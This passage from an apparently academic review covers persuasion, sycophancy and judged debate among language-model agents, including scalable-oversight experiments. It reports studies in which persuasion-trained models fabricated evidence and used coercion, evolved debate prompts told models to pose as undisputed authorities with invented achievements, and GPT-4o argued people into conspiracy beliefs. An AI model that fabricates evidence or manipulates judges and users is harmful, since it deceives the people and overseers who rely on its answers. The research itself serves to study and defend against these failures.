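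The first row of the table shows the effect of the form of the exchange. The arguments are the same as in the full-reasoning row, but models gave up fewer right answers when they compared the arguments side by side than when the opposing one came in a follow-up message. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 43.4% against 80.3%. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and gave up more right answers in the side-by-side comparison. Peers' replies also arrive in a follow-up message in the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, so agents in a debate may be easier to sway than the same models as outside readers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) supports this, reporting that all models became harder to persuade when asked to take the perspective of a third-person observer, though by different amounts for different kinds of argument.

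Every kind of challenge changed a larger share of wrong answers to right than of right answers to wrong, but the effect on accuracy again depends on how many first answers were right. In the balanced sample, the assertive message would raise accuracy by about 8.6 points, half the difference between its two columns. If 80 of 100 challenged answers were right at first, it would make about 61 of them wrong and correct about 19 of the other 20. Even the side-by-side comparison would make 25 right answers wrong and correct 11 wrong ones.

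### Fallacies and invented evidence

An unsound argument can still persuade. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, simulated multi-round debates between agents and found that they often produced fallacious arguments and changed their opinions in response to them. Two kinds of fallacy had a measurable effect. Fallacies of relevance bring in something beside the point, such as an appeal to pity. Fallacies of credibility rely on who is speaking, for example by citing an authority in place of evidence.

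The agents reliably moved toward agreement, but Cau and colleagues reject sycophancy as the explanation. A sycophantic agent would follow a peer in any direction, whereas these agents adopted an opinion more readily if it was more agreeable relative to how the discussion was framed. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore reflect how someone worded the topic. This result doesn't contradict the finding that pleasing personas lower accuracy, since the two studies used different tasks, only one of which had right answers.

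Appeals to credibility may work particularly well on models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared models' judgments of single arguments with whether those arguments had persuaded people. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. This pattern held even in the strongest model tested.

An agent rewarded for changing others' minds can also learn to make things up. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that sent arguments to a receiver. They rewarded the models only for how far the receiver's beliefs moved, whether or not the arguments were true. After training, the models fabricated evidence more than four times as often per game, and the number of different misaligned strategies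 they used per game, including fabrication and coercion, rose by more than a quarter. Of the remedies Wei and colleagues compared, combining advice on honest persuasion with a penalty for dishonest methods gave the best trade-off between persuasiveness and honesty, but the two remained hard to reconcile.

Most peer debates involve no such training, but the finding matters for designers who are considering rewarding agents for persuading others. Such a reward could lead to more of the arguments that make agents give up right answers.

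### When both debaters expect to win

Weighting replies by confidence, as Zhu and colleagues propose, works only if confidence reflects the strength of a case. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether debaters become less confident when they meet opposition. Ten models argued assigned sides of six policy motions in 60 debates, each with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, every debater privately stated its chance of winning.

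The average started at 72.9%, rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and reached 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with at least 75%.

Two opponents can't both be 75% likely to win, because exactly one of them wins and their chances must add up to 100%. If one side's chance is 75%, the other's is 25%, and a debater on the weaker side who states 75% overestimates its chance by 50 percentage points.

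Two reasonable debaters could still sometimes both state a 75% chance of winning, because in this experiment each could see its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Over many debates, though, the average stated chance should be 50%, since half of all debaters win. The actual average of 83.3% is therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence than any single pair of statements.

Differences in ability can't explain this overconfidence either. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable, their average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. No pair in that version ended with both sides above 75%. People can be overconfident in this way too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters,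 on average, put their chance of winning at 65%.

These debaters had to defend a side and were predicting whether they would win, which is different from believing that an answer is correct. Agents in a peer debate might have better grounds for their confidence. But if speaking in a debate makes an agent more confident whether or not its arguments are good, its peers should not treat that increase as further evidence for its answer.

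### Accepting good corrections

An agent that never changed its answer would resist every bad argument but gain nothing from debate, so Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both resistance to wrong answers and openness to right ones. A model that first answered an MMLU-Pro question correctly received three messages supporting a plausible wrong answer, and a model that first answered incorrectly received three supporting the right one. Each message began by asserting that the answer it supported was correct. Some contained only this assertion, while others added evidence, logic, an endorsement from an expert or an institution, or an appeal to positive or negative emotion. The table shows percentages after the third message, averaged over the seven kinds of message.

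| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 97.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every argument, so its high rate of accepting corrections doesn't show good judgment. GPT-4o was best at telling corrections from misleading arguments, with a gap of 34 points between the two columns, but it still gave up half of its right answers. (The abstract's figure of 27.32% for GPT-4o is its accuracy over all questions after misleading persuasion, down from 55.85%.) The newer Llama and Qwen versions gave up more right answers than the older ones, although the difference for Llama is small.

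*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. GPT-4o and its smaller version fit this pattern. But size is not decisive. In debates run by Yao and colleagues, pairs of the 70B Llama model had a higher collapse rate on CommonsenseQA than pairs of the 32B Qwen model. Being harder to persuade helps only if the model still accepts good arguments.

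A model can be trained both to resist misleading arguments and to accept corrections. Tan and colleagues build on the persuasion-balanced training of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, which was motivated by the concern that a model trained only to resist will become stubborn and one trained only to accept will become gullible. Tan and colleagues' version uses direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. Some pairs favour keeping the right answer after a misleading message, some favour accepting a correction, and others favour right first answers.

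After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54% on a set of safety questions. Tan and colleagues report that the model also became more open to corrections, which neither a cautionary prompt nor training in resistance alone achieved. The safety result may not carry over to exam questions, because the right option in the safety set is always the safe one. A model can therefore learn to choose the safe option regardless of the argument for the other. Exam questions have no such pattern, so the model has to judge the argument itself.

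*Group Perspective Matters*, introduced in the previous section, controls what each agent reads without changing the debating model's weights, so any improvement cannot come from the model itself having learned to answer the questions better. After each round, software measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One controller uses these similarities to decide which peers' replies each agent will see next. A second adjusts how much randomness each agent uses in its writing. Training rewards both controllers according to whether the group's final answer is correct.

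The method also calculates each agent's uncertainty from its similarity to the others. With five agents, the uncertainty is 5/(5 + E), where E is the sum of the agent's similarities to its four peers, each between 0 and 1. An agent with similarities of 0.9 to all four has an uncertainty of 0.58, and one with similarities of 0.3 has 0.81. The second agent gets the higher uncertainty even if it is the only one with the right answer. *Group Perspective Matters* presents its evidence as independent of the task, which makes the method easy to apply elsewhere but also means that a group can produce the same numbers whether the answer it agrees on is right or wrong. The controllers can learn when a majority is usually worth following on their training questions, but they can't check an argument, so an agent that reads a persuasive falsehood still has to find the error itself.

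## Do judges choose the true side or the better-presented one?

Judged debate depends on an idea from Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while its opponent only has to expose one false step. But the opponent must find that step, and the judge must recognise the refutation and give it more weight than a confident tone or a longer speech. In the prime-number example, the judge only had to check one number. Judges in experiments with language models usually read whole debates and decide which side made the better case, so presentation has more chances to influence them.

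### Debating a story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Two copies of a model read the story and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge, a person or a model, saw the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story.

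The debaters could quote from the story. Software compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those. Arguments were limited to 150 words so that a debater couldn't win by writing more.

The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

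| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap for a judge that couldn't, but not all of it. The people who answered without help had a different set of questions, so the 28-point gain in the human row is only approximate.

To test whether persuasive debaters help or mislead the judge, Khan and colleagues made twenty debaters from four models. Some produced several drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The researchers then used a tournament to give each debater an Elo rating. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

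Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Judges were therefore right more often when copies of a highly rated debater argued against each other. But more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because nobody challenged the consultants that defended wrong answers.

#### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also ran some debates with only arguments and others with only quotations. The model judge did worst with only arguments and best with only quotations, so in this task the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without verified quotations, a debater can invent a plot that fits its answer, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell that the plot is invented.

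Debaters can quote selectively even when their quotations are verified. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and Khan and colleagues read all of these cases. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but only if it finds it. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater on the right side had chosen its quotations badly, and the judge's inattention played a part in 25%. These human judges apparently erred more often because they lacked evidence than because a polished speech persuaded them.

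When the paper appeared, one critic objected that its title presents the outcome of particular experiments as a general rule, and suggested that "led" would be more accurate than "leads". Another accepted the title as ordinary shorthand but thought the abstract should have made clear that the result came from a single dataset, on which the debaters knew more than otherwise similar judges. The second objection matters because the debaters' extra knowledge is the judge's reason for listening to them.

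### When the judge has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Five others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, had no hidden text, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides, and four models of different strength acted as judges. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy answering alone.

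| Judge | Hidden article | Text questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself rather than a stronger model. Debate helped the middle judges slightly or not at all. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit in limited tests without hidden information, though only with judges as capable as the debaters. Even on questions about an article that could be hidden from the judge, every judge did better reading the article than following a debate about it.

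Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low standard, because the consultant was wrong half the time by design.

Persuasiveness was also less closely linked to accuracy than in the earlier study. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments when an article was hidden from the judge, but made little difference otherwise. Having Gemini Pro 1.5 pick the most persuasive of four drafts appeared to raise its persuasiveness rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

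Longer debates did not help the judges in either study. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In the study by Khan and colleagues, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second.

Part of the correct side's advantage may come from how developers train these models. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded, so the researchers chose plausible wrong answers to make this less common. When a debater concedes, the judge gets the right answer without having to recognise a refutation. A model that wasn't trained to be honest might concede less often, so both studies may overestimate how well debate would work with deceptive debaters.

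#### Arguing for the answer a model would give

A debater may be assigned a side that differs from the answer the model would give if asked directly. Kenton and colleagues therefore sorted their transcripts by the answer Gemini gives on its own, and treated the debater on that side as if it had chosen the side itself. Gemini's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

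A judge who heard only a consultant defending Gemini's own answer tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that answer, the judge caught many more wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Because Gemini's own answer was usually right, this can lower overall accuracy. On the tasks with an article, this kind of consultancy produced more accurate judgments than debate.

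Because Kenton and colleagues reused debates with assigned sides, the debaters didn't actually choose which side to argue. The results show how judges respond to a model's likely mistakes, but not whether a model argues more persuasively for the answer it would have chosen.

### A forceful falsehood against a restrained truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave the false side an advantage in style. They used questions from TruthfulQA and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each debate, one agent explained the true answer, another defended a false one, and a judge read both in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles. Each side wrote a single message and could not reply to the other.

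Their first measure, the persuasion override rate (POR), is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The second, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR), gives more weight to confident judgments. Let oᵢ be 1 if the judge picks the false answer to question i and 0 if it picks the true one, let cᵢ be its confidence, and let N be the number of questions. Then:

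POR = (1/N) Σ oᵢ

CW-POR = Σ oᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

To calculate the confidence, Agarwal and Khanna divide the judge's own rating by 5 and multiply the result by the higher of the two probabilities that the model assigns to the answers. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Suppose a judge answers four questions and gets one wrong. If its confidence is 0.9 on the wrong answer and 0.5 on the others, the weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%. With the confidence levels reversed, it is 0.5/3.2, or about 16%. The plain rate is 25% in both cases. Comparing the two rates is useful because the weighted rate is higher only if the judge is more confident when wrong. On its own, the weighted rate can mislead, because a judge that picks the false answer every time scores 100% even if its confidence is always close to zero. Agarwal and Khanna treat a high weighted rate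 as proof of confident error, which doesn't follow from the formula.

For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B and, more gently, for the Llama and Granite models, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4, a 14B model. Phi-4 also tended to report high confidence when it was wrong. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little information and that long ones leave more room for emotional language.

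The experiment can't show that style caused the errors, because the two sides had different instructions. The false side was told to argue forcefully and emotionally, with no hint of doubt, while the true side was told to explain its answer objectively and avoid persuasive techniques. The experiment had no condition in which both sides wrote neutrally, the styles were reversed, or the judge answered alone. Since the false answers in TruthfulQA are often common misconceptions, some judges may have favored them from the start. The results do show that small models often fail to choose the true answer when the side defending it argues neutrally and the other side argues forcefully.

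### Debaters selected for winning

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments one at a time. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) instead evolved whole debating strategies. Each strategy is an instruction in the debater's prompt, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates". They started with 35 strategies in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they had the strategies compete, discarded the worse half of each family (or the better half, in one family of deliberately inept strategies), and had a model write new variants of the rest. The debates again concerned stories that the judge could not read, but the published prompts mention no check on quotations.

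The persuasion condition kept strategies that convinced the judge, whether their answers were right or wrong. The truth condition kept pairs of strategies that helped the judge reach the right answer. Reedi and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap means the strategies worked well mainly on the questions used to select them. The table gives the gap in percentage points for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

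| Training questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −2.27 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −0.71 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.90 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

The largest reduction in the gap reported in the abstract, 13.94 points, comes from the 7B model with three training questions and three test questions. The margins of error for these gaps reflect variation between strategies, not chance in which three questions were in each set. With 100 questions, the difference favoured persuasion by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 points for the 72B model, and favoured truth by 1.6 points for the 32B model.

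Reedi and colleagues count persuasion as better in 10 of the 12 comparisons of the gap between accuracy on the training questions and on new ones, but they treat a lower gap as an improvement even when it is below zero. A gap of −7 means that accuracy was higher on the new questions, which doesn't show especially good generalisation. If the best gap is the one closest to zero, persuasion does better in nine of the 12. A small gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Selection for truth often gave higher accuracy on the training questions, while selection for persuasion often matched or exceeded it on new ones. Apart from their goals, the two conditions also differed in their instructions for writing variants and in whether they evolved single strategies or pairs.

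The evolved strategies are less reassuring. The deception family began with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". By the final generation, its surviving prompts were instructions to pose as the leading expert, list specific achievements and stress that other experts agreed. One includes the phrase "position yourself as the undisputed authority on the topic". A language model has no such achievements, so a debater that follows these prompts has to make them up. In one run with 100 questions, the logic family led for most generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two.

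Even so, in an example with the 7B model, strategies with higher ratings also tended to produce more accurate judgments on new questions (a correlation of 0.892). The example covered all seven families, including deliberately inept strategies that probably strengthened the correlation. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

### When persuasion helps the truth and when it doesn't

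These findings are compatible if persuasive skill has a different effect when both sides have it than when only one does. Under the Elo formula, the judge is right with probability 1/(1 + 10^((d − a)/400)), where a is the advantage of defending the truth and d is the false side's advantage in skill, both in rating points.

Suppose that defending the truth gives a debater an advantage of 100 Elo points. If both debaters are equally skilled, the judge is right 64% of the time. If both are more skilled and use the evidence better, so that the advantage rises to 200 points, the judge is right 76% of the time. But if the advantage stays at 100 points and the debater on the false side is 200 points more skilled, the judge is right only 36% of the time.

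Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same debater, so general persuasive skill cancelled out, leaving only the advantage of arguing for the truth. Reedi and colleagues did the same. When both copies claim to be the leading authority, those claims may also cancel out, and the judge has to rely on something else. Agarwal and Khanna gave persuasive skill to only one side. Their true side had no verified evidence to point to and no chance to answer, so the advantage of arguing for the truth was probably small.

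Judged debate is therefore safer when both sides argue equally well and the judge can check at least some of their claims. Peer debate guarantees neither condition. The agent with the right answer may argue less well than the others and, as earlier sections described, is often the only one with that answer.

### What model judges favour besides the argument

A model judge can also prefer one side because its arguments are longer. Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to those that wrote more. Judges favoured longer arguments even when they were of lower quality, so the main experiment had a strict word limit. This preference may have influenced the evolved strategies too, since the prompts in the logic family grew from about ten words to more than 200. Reedi and colleagues mention two possible causes of this growth: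 the judges' preference for length and the simpler explanation that longer instructions are more specific.

The order of the answers also matters. Some model judges changed their verdict when Khan and colleagues swapped the labels A and B without changing the arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes assigned more than 98% probability to its choice and then chose the other answer after the swap. Kenton and colleagues saw a stronger preference for the answer in one position in debates than in their other procedures. Judging twice, with the answers swapped, removes the advantage of position from each comparison, though Kenton and colleagues found that randomizing the order was enough to measure average accuracy.

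Khan and colleagues' model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to distrust them. They were overconfident in their verdicts, while the people who judged the same debates were slightly underconfident. Kenton and colleagues suspect that model judges also favor their own model family, because both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, but they didn't test this separately.

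These measurements come from 2023 and 2024 models, and newer judges may have weaker or different biases. The evidence is better for length and position than for confidence. In Agarwal and Khanna's study, the side that sounded more certain was also more emotional and always wrong. None of these studies varied only how certain an argument sounds while keeping its claims the same.

### People as judges

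*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. Khan and colleagues' human judges, by contrast, had no reason to care which answer about a science-fiction story was right. The researchers in the 2025 study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views, and asked them to judge claims about it, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each person gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The models on both sides could consult and cite reference sources. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts before and after, from 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy.

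| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the latter was not statistically significant. Much of the difference came from people giving up a right answer, which those with mainstream views did in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

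In the consultancy sessions, each person heard from a single adviser. When this consultant disagreed with the person's first verdict and was right, the person ended with the right answer 74.7% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person gave up a right answer 50.7% of the time. People therefore had some, but limited, ability to tell good advice from bad.

Debate also made people's confidence somewhat more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after a debate, people's confidence carried little information about whether they were right.

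Emotional appeals were rare in these sessions. Two models classified the arguments, and the most common category was presenting conflicting evidence. But no group read the sources without debaters, so the experiment can't separate the value of the arguments from that of the evidence they cited.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the debates with model judges. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. With a persona based on a participant's background and beliefs, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so most of the improvement can't have come from arguments tailored to the judge.

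#### One persuader and no opponent

Outside experiments, people usually hear from one model at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge in a consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied this situation in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it.

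A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People also rated the model more positively, and trusted AI more afterward, when it had argued for the conspiracy. If researchers had used these ratings to measure the quality of the conversations, the misleading ones would have scored higher.

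A revised version of the study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), covers several newer models whose prompts allowed them to lie. Truth again had no consistent advantage in the average change of belief, but it had some advantages on other measures. Arguments against a conspiracy produced more large changes in belief than arguments for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. Conversations against the conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations in favour had little effect on them.

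The most effective remedy was an instruction to give only accurate information. It greatly reduced the models' ability to promote conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely to promote them. Like Khan and colleagues' verified quotations, the instruction makes it harder to support a false answer with invented facts. But it relies on the model to check itself, and anyone who wants to mislead people can leave it out of the prompt.

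## When an agent says it agrees, has its own answer changed?

An agent that tells a peer "I agree" may have adopted the peer's answer, may have held the same answer all along, or may be following an instruction to be friendly. Qian measured the same debates on opinion questions in five ways: the agreement an agent reported, the agreement in its text, changes in its chosen option, changes in its token probabilities, and the difference between its first and last positions.

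### Fifty opinion questions in three tones

The questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. One is whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl, and another is which of four dangers most threatens the world. Qian removed questions about personal experience or an unnamed country and drew 50 at random from the 60 that remained.

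Two or three agents debated each question. One setup used only copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. Another used three models from the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. The third combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines. Agents spoke one at a time, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three.

Each agent first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph defending it. On every later turn, it wrote one response containing a reply to a peer's message, a label for how far it agreed with that message, its current option and a new paragraph defending it. The other agents saw only the reply.

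Qian also assigned each turn a friendly, hostile or neutral tone. On friendly turns, the agent was told to look for common ground and concede points readily. On hostile turns, it was told to attack every position, including its own, and to agree only if it was convinced after trying hard to refute the position. Neutral turns had no added instruction. Agents saw only the instruction for the current turn, and had none when they gave their first answer.

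### Agreement in the label and in the text

The table shows how agents labelled their replies in the two-agent debates, as a percentage of replies.

| Agents | Strongly agree, friendly | Strongly agree, neutral | Strongly agree, hostile | Leaning agree, hostile | Leaning disagree, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 12.0 |
| Same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 57.7 | 23.0 |
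| Mixed families | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 46.0 | 43.7 |

With the three-agent debates included, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. The rates under neutral instructions were close to those under friendly ones, so these models mostly agree unless a prompt discourages it. They disagreed strongly in only 9 of 7,797 replies. Under hostile instructions, copies of the same model usually still agreed, but with qualifications, while models from different families disagreed much more often.

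The agents might have changed only their labels to suit the tone instruction. To check, Qian had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash read each reply and the message it answered, then rate the reply's agreement without seeing the label or the instruction. Its rating matched the agent's label in 81.8–92.2% of replies, depending on the mix and group size. It confirmed nearly every "strongly agree", but also gave that rating to 19–28% of the replies that agents had labelled "leaning agree". Qian checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with 43. The tone instructions therefore changed what agents wrote as well as how they labelled it. But an instruction that discourages agreement can make an agent write a disagreeing reply without changing its answer to the survey question.

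A "strongly agree" label also doesn't mean that anyone was persuaded, because it refers to the peer's message. On the university question, Inkling and Terra both started with "completely disagree". In a hostile turn, Terra disputed two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right, but still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections, labelled its reply "leaning agree" and kept its original answer.

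### When agents switched options

In the two-agent debates, agents changed their chosen option in 4.1% of turns with the same model, 5.2% with the same family and 4.8% with mixed families. They were most likely to switch after conceding to an objection. When a peer had leaned towards disagreement and the agent strongly agreed with that reply, the agent switched every time in the same-model and same-family debates, and 55% of the time in the mixed-family ones. These figures come from only 16 to 20 turns for each type of debate. Agents that responded to an objection by leaning towards disagreement switched at most 3.1% of the time.

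An explicit concession is thus a better sign of a changed answer than agreement in general. But it is not independent evidence, because the agent wrote its label and its option in the same response and was prompted to keep its option consistent with its reply. These figures also cannot show whether a friendly tone makes agents switch more often, since Qian groups the switches by agreement label and not by tone.

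An agent can also switch answers without changing its view much. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue, Terra chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation harms nobody and that the same standards apply to all relationships. Inkling objected that, in a survey, this option could look like a refusal to answer. Terra called the point persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable", but gave much the same moral reasons as before. It had changed its reading of the question more than its moral view. Inkling did the reverse when it conceded a point on the university question, keeping its option but dropping one of its reasons.

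### Two measurements of probability

A model that keeps its answer may still become less certain of it. Qian tested this on Qwen and Inkling, whose token probabilities are accessible, by sending them separate requests that were not added to the debate. Each contained the discussion so far and replaced the tone instruction with a neutral request for a single letter.

One measurement follows the probability of the option the agent already holds. If c is the option it chose on its previous turn t′, the change by the current turn t is

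Δp = p_t(c) − p_t′(c),

where p_t and p_t′ are the probabilities just before each turn. These barely moved. On average, Qwen's probability for its current option went from 92.1% to 95.5%, and Inkling's from 96.3% to 96.9%. After a peer had disagreed, Qwen's rose by 3.0 percentage points and Inkling's fell by 1.3.

This stability may not reflect a firm opinion. Qian left each agent's first debate turn out of these averages because the prompt for the earlier reading contained only the question. In that comparison, Qwen's probability for its chosen option rose from 45.9% to 93.0%, which Qian attributes to the agent having stated an answer at all. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model tends to repeat its own answer when it sees that answer in the prompt. A probability of 95% may therefore partly measure consistency with what the agent has already written. The requests also switched off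 the models' reasoning, so they captured an immediate answer, while in the debate the agents reasoned before replying.

#### Comparing an argument with filler

The other measurement concerns the agent's reasons. Qian showed an agent the paragraph it had written before the current turn and asked it to rate the whole text from A (completely disagree) to G (completely agree), which count as 1 to 7. If p(k) is the probability of rating k, the expected rating is

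μ = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 7·p(7).

Qian calculated this twice, once with the peer's actual message in the prompt and once with neutral filler of about the same length, a repeated sentence about a moderator noting the time. The effect of the argument is

Δ = μ(argument) − μ(filler).

Suppose that after the filler, an agent gives its paragraph a 7 with probability 0.8 and a 6 with probability 0.2. Its expected rating is 6.8. If the probabilities after the argument are 0.1 for a 7, 0.8 for a 6 and 0.1 for a 5, the expected rating is 6.0 and Δ is −0.8.

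Since the two prompts differ only in the incoming message and are about equally long, extra length can't explain a drop in the rating.

When a peer strongly agreed, Qwen rated its own paragraph almost the same after the argument as after the filler. When the peer disagreed, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. In the cases where both agents leaned towards disagreement, its expected rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Qwen supported its paragraph a little less but kept its answer, and the probability of its option hardly changed. Inkling's rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 cases.

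A study that records only the chosen option would miss this kind of softening. The softening is not yet evidence of genuine revision, though, because the filler, unlike the real message, contains neither an argument nor any sign that a peer disagrees. Qwen may have lowered its rating because of the argument or because a peer objected. A control message of the same length that objected without giving a reason could separate these two explanations.

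### First and last positions

Across the six combinations of mix and group size, agents ended with the option they started with 92.2–96.6% of the time. No agent changed its option in more than 12.4% of its debates. In a sample of the written positions, Gemini found a different conclusion at most 6.4% of the time.

Agents reported high agreement but rarely changed their answers. These findings are compatible because the averages include pairs that chose the same option, and an agent that strongly agrees with such a peer has no reason to switch. The prompts also favoured stability, since they kept each agent's initial answer in view and included an instruction not to change position merely because it had to be reported again. Qian had no condition in which agents answered again without peers, so some of the few changes might have happened without peer influence, like those in Hao and colleagues'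 no-peer control.

#### Disagreement on instruction

Perhaps the agents kept their positions because nobody opposed them seriously. Qian tested this in 300 continuations of the mixed-family debates. One agent, the challenger, had private instructions to argue against the message it was answering and give concrete reasons. The other agent then replied as usual. The table compares that agent's replies with those in the original debates.

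| The other agent's response | Original debate | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with the challenger | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leaned towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Changed its conclusion, as judged from its text | 5.0% | 6.7% |
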